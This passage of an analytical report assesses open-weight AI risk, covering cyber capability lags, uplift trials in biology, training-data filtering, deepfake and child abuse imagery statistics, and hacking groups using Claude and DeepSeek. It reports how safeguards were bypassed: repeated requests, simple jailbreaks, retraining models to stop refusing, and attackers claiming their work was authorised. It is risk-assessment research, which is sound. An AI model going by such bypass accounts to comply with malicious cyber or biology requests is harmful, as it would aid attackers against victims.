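where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger would solve it about 91% of the time. The method makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, but the result still depends on which tests went in.

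| Test | Evaluator | Open model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow cyber tasks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| The same | AISI | V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The same | AISI | V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Combined cyber score | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
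| Combined overall score | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Building exploits | Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| CyberGym, finding known flaws | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Slightly above Mythos 5 | None |

The last row uses Z.ai's launch figures, which *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports as 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

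CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the leading models by less on cyber than overall. Epoch AI found the opposite. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3's cyber ability at the level of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, while Epoch's general index showed an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The disagreement may be partly because the two organisations looked at different models in different months, but they also used different tests.

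The general and cyber lags also moved in different directions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its estimates, puts the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Over a similar period, the lag AISI found in cyber capabilities shrank.

Easy tests hide differences between models. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. With both scores so close to the maximum, the test could not show a large gap. On PortBench, which asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits a particular era of models, and that it is a mistake to compare all models on one fixed set of benchmarks.

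Test answers may also have been in the models' training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a test CAISI had written and never published. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 for the same problem by planting flaws in open-source programs and asking the model to find them. Code memorized from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some runs it gave the model an early clue, and in others it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too, so it is unclear whether memorization makes the lag between open and closed models look larger or smaller.

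An evaluator could also change a model's apparent level considerably by giving it a larger token budget, which lets it run for longer. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones on 291 hacking tasks. It rated each model by how long the hardest tasks it could handle would take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex's rating rose from 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million.

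I would not average these figures, since they measure different things.

### Safeguards in the released models

CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block suspicious requests, to measure the models' full ability. The public can't use the models in that state. An attacker may therefore find a weaker open model more useful than a stronger closed model with its filters and monitoring in place.

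The open models had weak safeguards. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's narrow tasks, but complied after a few repeat attempts. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests in CAISI's test, but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that did not mention a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

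Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 better. Baptista and Chen describe systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to reject malicious tasks. But people who download the weights can often remove these protections, as with other open models.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, without altering the model. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, so an outside replication would be useful. More elaborate techniques might have worked on Claude. Irregular likewise found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios.

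### Finding the same flaws without Mythos

Some security researchers doubt that restricting Mythos kept much capability from attackers. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. The security firm Aisle claimed that its own AI system outperformed Mythos in several tests. SecureWorld's *Alert* said that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. If cheaper tools can do the same work, open models trail closed ones by less than the institutes' tests suggest, and a new open release adds less risk.

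The value of such a reproduction depends on what the testers give the model at the start. Once Anthropic has described a flaw, a tester can show another model the few lines that contain it and ask what is wrong. That is far easier than searching millions of lines with no hint, and the tester can ignore false alarms because they already know the answer. The 2024 comparison of ChatGPT and Llama 2 used this easier kind of test. A fair reproduction would start from the whole program, use a model trained before anyone published the flaw, and count the false alarms. Aisle's claim is also about a complete system, including the software that directs the AI, so we can't tell from it what an open model would achieve alone.

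GLM-5.2 could match Mythos Preview at finding flaws and still be far behind at exploiting them. In CAISI's own run of ExploitBench, which gives the model the flaw at the start, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

### From ability to attacks

High scores and weak safeguards show that someone could use an open model for a serious attack, but not how often this will happen. That also depends on how many people try, how well their targets are defended, and whether the attackers could have managed with other tools. The two institutes concluded from K3's one complete run that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directs it and provides the initial access. Testing the model can't measure how many such networks exist or how many criminals want to attack them this way.

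Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that criminals who run such models privately could manage teams of hacking agents with nobody monitoring them. This is plausible, but it rests on what the models can do rather than on recorded attacks. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. That is only mildly reassuring, because a month is a short time to prepare, carry out and investigate a major attack, and an attacker who runs the model on private hardware leaves no record with its developer.

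## Controlled experiments on misuse

Researchers use uplift trials to measure how much a model helps people. They randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare the results. Capability tests don't measure this because they test the model on its own, while a person using it may ask the wrong questions or fail to notice a wrong answer. Most uplift trials concern biology, because of the fear that a chatbot could teach novices skills that normally take years of training.

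### How an uplift trial works

Controlled experiments randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, so the groups differ only by chance and by access to the model. Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't would be misleading, because the users may be more skilled or motivated. Both groups get the same task, and ideally the graders don't know who had the model. The control group can normally use the internet, since a model that repeats public web pages adds little to what people can already find.

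uplift = average score with the model − average score without it

Researchers often report a ratio instead. If 20% of the group with the model and 10% of the group without it succeed, the ratio is 2. They add a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true ratio in 95% of repeated trials. If the interval runs from 0.5 to 4, the model may have halved the success rate, quadrupled it or made no difference. Such a result doesn't establish an effect or rule one out.

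A control group with no AI at all is a pre-AI baseline, whereas the effect of openness needs a different comparison:

effect of openness = average score with the open model − average score with the same model behind a monitored service

### From written plans to the laboratory

The first studies asked people only to find information or write plans. Soice and colleagues (2023) had students without scientific training question chatbots about pandemics, but used no control group. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), at the research organisation RAND, gave small teams seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Judges found no significant difference between the plans of teams with a chatbot and those with only the internet. Patwardhan and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, ran a randomised trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale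 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Later computer-based tests found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had taken. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

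The headline figure makes the design look stronger than it was. Only the 47 participants who did the programming tasks were randomised. The other ten answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, switching between the two conditions in a fixed order. Still, Zhang and colleagues had more participants than some earlier trials, which they say had as few as eight to ten. They also report that Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

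*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Neither group was taught how to do the tasks.

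Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with models being a large help or a large hindrance. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

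On the smaller outcomes, people with models tended to do better. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people succeeded with models than without. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end of that range makes a tenfold effect on such tasks very unlikely for models of that period. The trial did not cover a whole project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

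One explanation for the gap between the computer and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing or watching. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Another explanation is bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. A 2026 model gave correct advice where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong materials and method. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the 2025 result is already out of date.

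The main models that the researchers named in these trials were all closed. The results are still relevant to open models, because Hong and colleagues used models without their outer filters, and someone running an open model privately has none either. Since open models were only months behind on general tests, comparable ones were probably available by early 2026. The laboratory trial is therefore modestly reassuring about open models of that generation, but not about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

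In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If closed models' safeguards stop so few people, publishing weights adds less risk than it otherwise would. However, these participants were working for the researchers and had no reason to fear an account ban or a police investigation.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

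The biology test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss was part of a larger study by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an expert attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build an equally good model from scratch. They first retrained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0%. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

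OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model, o3. On four internal biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the others. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. Retraining barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. It stayed below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

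One argument for releasing gpt-oss was that it was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" threshold in its safety framework. In biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Another argument was that gpt-oss added little marginal risk, because existing open models already came close to it on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say that these findings contributed to the decision to release. They also acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up, and say that absolute risk has to count as well.

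The comparison with other open models may overstate what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not retrain those models, and they might have scored higher if it had. For the biology comparison with o3, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as a stand-in for what attackers could get by evading its safeguards. The public never had that version. If the safeguards on the real service worked even partly, the scores understate what gpt-oss gave attackers relative to o3.

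The attacker OpenAI imagined is also very different from the novices in the laboratory trial. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) argues that developers should specify the attacker, including their skills, organisation, money and time, before running a test. Otherwise, readers can easily take a result about beginners as reassurance about experts, or the reverse.

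Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation, so outside researchers carried one out. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the model had similar abilities in sensitive areas to the closed models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but refused far fewer requests related to weapons. Kimi K2.5 did well on some hacking tasks but did not match the best models at finding and exploiting flaws without help. The evaluation did not test people using the model, so its results give reason to expect uplift but do not measure it.

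### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Developers can't recall a dangerous open model once it's released, but they might be able to keep it from learning the dangerous material during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about sensitive biology. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

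When the questions did not list possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance on biology related to biological threats. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When they tried to teach the models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as much as the best protections added after training could withstand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, that fewer than 100 examples can undo some of those later protections.

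Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. But their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think this text may be the real obstacle, and point out that a harmless research set of this kind, with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering may therefore stop novices but not experts who have the data.

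A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing when a forbidden topic comes up, prevented them from using the passage. No combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

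Maiwald and colleagues found less durable protection in models that work with proteins instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses and left other predictions almost unchanged. One virus family accounted for most of the loss. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, about $80 of computing time restored the predictive ability lost through filtering.

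OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were also discouraging. The company roughly halved several of the model's biology training datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on how developers filter the data. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

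Newer methods look stronger, at least on small models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual pieces of text from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest models learned medicine as poorly as if they had trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to about a 30-fold cut. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression of medical knowledge during training. Restoring that knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

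All these methods require the developer to decide in advance what the model should not learn. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability just before release would rather remove it from the finished model. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested methods for doing that against three requirements: the removal had to work after training, survive tampering and leave useful skills intact. No method met all three. For now, the developer's more reliable options are to train the model again or keep its weights private.

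### The missing comparison

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to either an open model or the same model behind a monitored service. Gopal and colleagues (2023) came fairly close by having participants put the same malicious questions to the open model Llama 2 and to a copy altered to remove its refusals. The altered copy gave much more of the requested information. But each participant used both versions, neither was a monitored service, and nobody worked with the internet alone.

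Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, where the company's filter was active, with K3 on another host without that filter. This is close to the right comparison of systems, but reasoning mode was also on in the first case and off in the second, so either change could explain a difference in behaviour. The audit also did not randomise any people.

A direct trial could test one open-weight model under several conditions. The control group should have access to existing open models, because an attacker would have those even without the new release.

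| Group | Access | What the comparison with the previous group shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The internet and existing open models | Starting point |
| 2 | The same, plus the new model on a monitored service | What a closed launch adds |
| 3 | The same as group 1, plus the new model on a private computer | What removing outer filters, monitoring and bans adds |
| 4 | The same as group 3, with a version of the new model that does not refuse | What removing the trained refusals adds |

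The difference between groups 4 and 2 is the effect of openness for someone who can obtain an altered copy. Researchers would have to give groups 2 and 3 the same weights, settings and computing allowance. They would also have to prepare the computers themselves, so that the experiment doesn't also measure whether participants can install the model, which is a useful but separate question.

Such a trial would need many people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual significance level, each group needs about

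*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 30% succeed with the monitored service and 40% with the open model, each group needs about 353 people (*n*), or roughly 1,400 across four groups. A laboratory study of that size is hard to imagine, but it is more realistic for tasks on a computer. Recruiters for the study in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams.

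### Harmless proxies and their limits

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to try to make a real weapon with an unrestricted model, because anyone who succeeded would pose a new danger. Even a safe trial might teach people how to get around safeguards, so an ethics board would have to review both the tasks and what the researchers publish. Hong and colleagues' study had such a review, and a separate board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts authorised its publication.

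Researchers could avoid this problem by forbidding a harmless task. Suppose the task is to restore an antique clock, and the monitored service treats clock repair as if it were weapons work. It refuses direct questions, flags suspicious ones, and closes accounts after repeated attempts. Participants earn a bonus for a working clock. The researchers can then measure how many people in each group succeed, how much time the safeguards add, and how many people give up or turn to an older open model. They would need to repeat the trial with several topics, since a filter may detect questions about clocks more easily than questions about biology.

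Having volunteers repair clocks as a proxy for misuse can't test much of what monitoring is for. A volunteer who loses an account loses only a bonus, while a criminal may go to prison, and fear of prison could keep some people from trying at all. Records of conversations can also help the police after an attack. If the monitored group did as well as the others, we could conclude that the safeguards hardly slow down people who are willing to try. The case for keeping weights private would then depend mainly on deterrence and detection.

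## Observed misuse: sexual imagery

Experiments reveal little about how people behave when they risk arrest. Records of real misuse reveal more, and some of the most detailed concern fake sexual images of real people and child sexual abuse imagery. Participants in the debate often call these the clearest documented harm from open release, and Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of sexual images made without consent to be considerable. The records show that people have used open image models to make such images on a large scale, but they are much weaker evidence of how many would exist if developers had kept those models closed.

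### Private use and small add-on files

Many open image models are small enough to run on a home computer, without filters and where the developer cannot see how they are used. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. According to its 2023 report, *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*, offenders could legally download everything they needed and then generate images offline, where nobody could detect them.

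Open weights also let users adapt a model to a particular person. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the model's own weights alone and trains a small add-on. Where the original model multiplies its data by a large table of numbers *W*, the adapted model uses

*W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two narrow tables whose product is the same size as *W*. If *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds 9 million numbers. If *B* has only 16 columns and *A* only 16 rows, the two together hold 96,000, about 1% as many. The file is therefore easy to share, and anyone with the base model can use it. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found creators who had needed as few as 20 photographs of a person. Add-ons also have plenty of innocent uses, such as teaching a model a style of drawing.

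### Fifteen million downloads

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute studied the supply of these files. They first collected data from Civitai, a site for sharing image models, on every model whose creator had tagged it "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439 of them, four-fifths of which were LoRA add-ons. Together, the models had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. About 2,800 people had uploaded them. One account had uploaded 975, while about half the uploaders had shared only one. Creators used the tag loosely, and at least one of the "celebrities" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

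The researchers then took 15,349 variants of two popular families of open models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those that hardly anyone used. They judged from the names and descriptions that 2,081 were meant to depict a real person. Of these, 96% depicted women.

The download figure does not measure how many victims or images there were, because one person may download many models, and each can produce thousands of pictures or none. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they could not check what the models produced. Not every deepfake is sexual. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave creators a reason to leave such tags off. The study also did not cover models that people kept to themselves or shared privately.

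Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. The timing suggests that a better open model led people to make more deepfake add-ons. It doesn't show how many more, because uploads were already rising and some creators would otherwise have made the same add-ons for Stable Diffusion.

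### What happened when a platform changed its rules

At the time of the Oxford study, Civitai's rules covered sexual pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them, so a creator could comply by advertising such a model with a picture of the person clothed. Hugging Face's rules were stricter and prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it. Hawkins and colleagues still found 197 deepfake models there, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent.

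Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. It did so under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which also reports that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, about 15% of the number the Oxford researchers had counted on Civitai. The ban therefore moved at least some of the models to a site that already prohibited such models. The rest may have become harder to find or moved to other sites and private drives.

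These figures can't show whether people made fewer deepfakes after the ban, because anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it. Researchers could still use the ban as a natural experiment if they found a measure of harm that doesn't depend on either site, such as reports from victims.

Enforcement at Hugging Face has been patchy. In July 2025 the news site Transformer sent the company links to models for making sexual deepfakes. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the company removed some of the models but did not ban the prolific uploaders. A June 2026 follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found one user with more than a dozen tools explicitly meant for making nude images of public figures, including sitting members of Congress. Most of the uploaders from the year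 before still seemed to have accounts, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content. These reports show that enforcement has failed in some cases, but not how often it fails, because the journalists went looking for violations.

Some misuse of open models doesn't require a download. Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", demonstrations that visitors use in a web browser. The watchdog AI Forensics examined popular Spaces and set up some of its own. Its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual, and that 83% of those, or about six in ten of all monitored requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. In a separate test, seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a clothed woman, according to a letter to Hugging Face published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

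These results may not be typical of Spaces in general, most of which have nothing to do with editing photographs. But in a Space, the platform could monitor requests much as a closed developer can, so it could block this misuse without restricting the weights.

### Counting child abuse imagery

The Stanford Internet Observatory's June 2023 study traced most of the realistic computer-generated child abuse images it found to Stable Diffusion. That December, the Observatory's David Thiel reported more than 3,000 suspected abuse images in a public dataset that developers had used to train early open image models. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. Thiel could check the dataset because it was public, whereas outsiders can't inspect the training data of most closed models.

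IWF has produced the longest series of counts, through forum studies and annual hotline totals. In September 2023 its analysts studied one dark-web forum, where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. They assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and concluded that 2,978 were. Citi Newsroom (2024) reported that a similar review in spring 2024 found 3,512 images and videos, 17% more. The annual totals exclude the forum studies and come from IWF's hotline, which handles reports from the public and also searches for material.

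| Period | What IWF counted | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Criminal AI images on one forum | 2,978 | Not counted |
| Spring 2024 | Criminal AI material on one forum, 30 days | 3,512 in all | Included in the total |
| 2024 | Realistic AI material, hotline | About 7,050 | 13 |
| 2025 | Realistic AI material, hotline | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | AI images, hotline | 6,310 | Not included |

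The 2024 total comes from the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. The 2025 figures come from its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* and *Harm without limits* (2026). The most recent count comes from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

How fast the problem seems to be growing depends on whether one counts reports or the images and videos in them. Between 2024 and 2025, reports containing realistic AI imagery rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The number of images and videos rose by only 14%, because the average report contained fewer of them. Still images fell by about a third, but videos increased enough to raise the total. Still images then rose again, with 40% more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. AI material made up only about 1%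 of the abuse images IWF acted on in 2025.

All of these counts are subject to detection bias. Analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, so as the images become more realistic, analysts will probably mistake more of them for photographs. IWF also can't see encrypted chats or private computers, where someone running an open model is most likely to keep the results. But because the hotline actively searches for material, a count can rise even if the amount of material does not, since analysts may have searched more or known better where to look.

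Victims' own reports provide a different measure. British under-18s can use the Report Remove service to ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken off the internet, and since 2025 they have been able to say if they think an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counted 397 reports in which the child said this in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026. These reports don't depend on an analyst recognising AI, but the child usually can't know what software someone used.

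The Internet Watch Foundation's totals can't be divided into images from open models and those from closed ones. Evidence about which models offenders use comes mainly from what they write to each other. In 2023 the "overwhelming" consensus on offenders' forums favoured one open-source tool, according to TechInformed's *Internet set to become awash with AI generated child abuse images*. Some users complained that its latest version made sexual content harder to produce. This suggests a developer's precautions can have some effect, though the earlier versions were already public.

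In 2026 the IWF still described open-source systems as offenders' "tool of choice". On one forum in December 2025, its analysts found 202 custom models, some of which offenders had trained on images of known victims. They also saw offenders warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, because the company might keep records that could identify them. Some forums banned users who tried such services. This is direct evidence that monitoring deters some offenders, which a trial with volunteers could not have shown. But people who post on these forums are probably more careful than most offenders, and someone who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate may never visit one.

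### Grok and other closed services

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as more explicit ones, so its estimate can't be compared with the IWF's counts of criminal material. By mid-January xAI had limited the feature on X to paying users and announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes.

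None of this misuse required downloadable weights. A closed developer can monitor and refuse requests but may choose not to, and one permissive service can be enough for people who don't mind leaving a record. If every open image model disappeared, some of their users would switch to such a service, which lowers the marginal risk of open models.

However, the Grok case doesn't show how many would switch. Grok was built into a social network, where the photographs were already on the screen and a user only had to type a request. Many who did so would probably never have installed an image model. Their images added to those from open models, and are better evidence of the effect of convenience than of what users of open models would do without them. xAI could also change Grok for everyone at once, which is an advantage of closed models.

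Other hosted tools are harder to classify. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores and found that 109 could make sexual deepfakes, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 31 websites for making such images, with a combined 21 million visits a month, according to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*. An app or website may look like a closed service but run an open model on its own servers. If so, open release contributed to the harm even though users never downloaded the model. Unless researchers know which models these services run, they can't count them as evidence for or against open release.

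### How much would have happened anyway

Sexual imagery is the best-documented misuse of open models, in the sense that evidence supports its being real and widespread. This evidence comes from independent sources: Civitai's download records, the custom models on offenders' forums and the forum discussions. It is less clear how much harm open release added, and the amount probably varies between groups of users.

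Open release probably made the most difference for offenders who avoid monitored services. Without open models, they could still have edited photographs by hand or traded existing abuse imagery, which makes up the great majority of what IWF finds, but they would have lacked an easy way to make new images of a particular child in private. The added harm is less certain for people who want a single fake nude of someone they know, since an app or a permissive chatbot may work just as well. If the app runs an open model, though, it might not exist without open release.

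Any single release may have mattered less than open image models as a whole. If Stability AI had kept Stable Diffusion private in 2022, another developer might have published a similar model some months later. Withholding a new image model today doesn't remove the old ones, but the jump in uploads after Flux came out suggests that a better model can still increase misuse.

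## Observed misuse: cyberattacks, fraud and incident counts

A language model's role in a cyberattack is harder to observe than a fake image, which investigators can find without knowing who made it. A hacker's exchanges with a model usually stay private, and the finished attack may look the same whichever model the hacker used. Most public evidence about which models criminals choose comes either from AI companies that monitor their own customers or from computers that criminals failed to secure.

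### Four groups with exposed servers

In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had let AI systems carry out large parts of their attacks between May and August. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, reports that the groups mostly used versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models. CrowdStrike could see this because all four groups had left their servers open to anyone on the internet.

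One group, working in Spanish and English, broke into at least 15 health care organisations in Argentina and seems to have stolen medical records from at least one. It used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A Chinese-speaking group broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia, mainly with Claude Opus 4.8. The other two groups, one Russian-speaking and one Indonesian-speaking, had less technical skill but compromised several targets. All four got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming that the work was authorised.

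The first group used both V4 Pro and Opus 4.5, even though in AISI's tests V4 Pro did about as well on narrow hacking tasks and cost far less. The group may have found Claude better at long attacks, where V4 Pro did badly in the same tests, or it may have liked Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The risk that Anthropic would notice did not deter the group.

Open models probably added little to these four campaigns, since the attackers used Claude for most of the work. According to CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses that the victims could have fixed, and almost always used older models rather than the newest. But the cases can't show what the groups, which already had DeepSeek's models, would have done if Claude had refused more firmly.

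The sample is also small, and its four groups were unusually careless because they left their servers exposed. Exposed servers reveal the use of both open and closed models, so this evidence is fairer than a closed developer's report on its own customers. However, hackers who secure their servers may also be more likely to run private models, in which case CrowdStrike's sample understates the use of open models.

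Cost may matter as much as secrecy when attackers choose a model. Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that CrowdStrike concluded the main barrier to larger campaigns of this kind was the budget for tokens, not the difficulty of the engineering. That would draw attackers to cheap models, most of which are open, even if they did not care whether a model was open.

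### Open weights on somebody's server

DeepSeek had a more prominent role in an espionage campaign that CrowdStrike reported a week later. A group linked to China targeted more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a break-in at an interior ministry in the Middle East. Again, the attackers had intermittently exposed their own files. No government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings when Bot Mutiny reported them.

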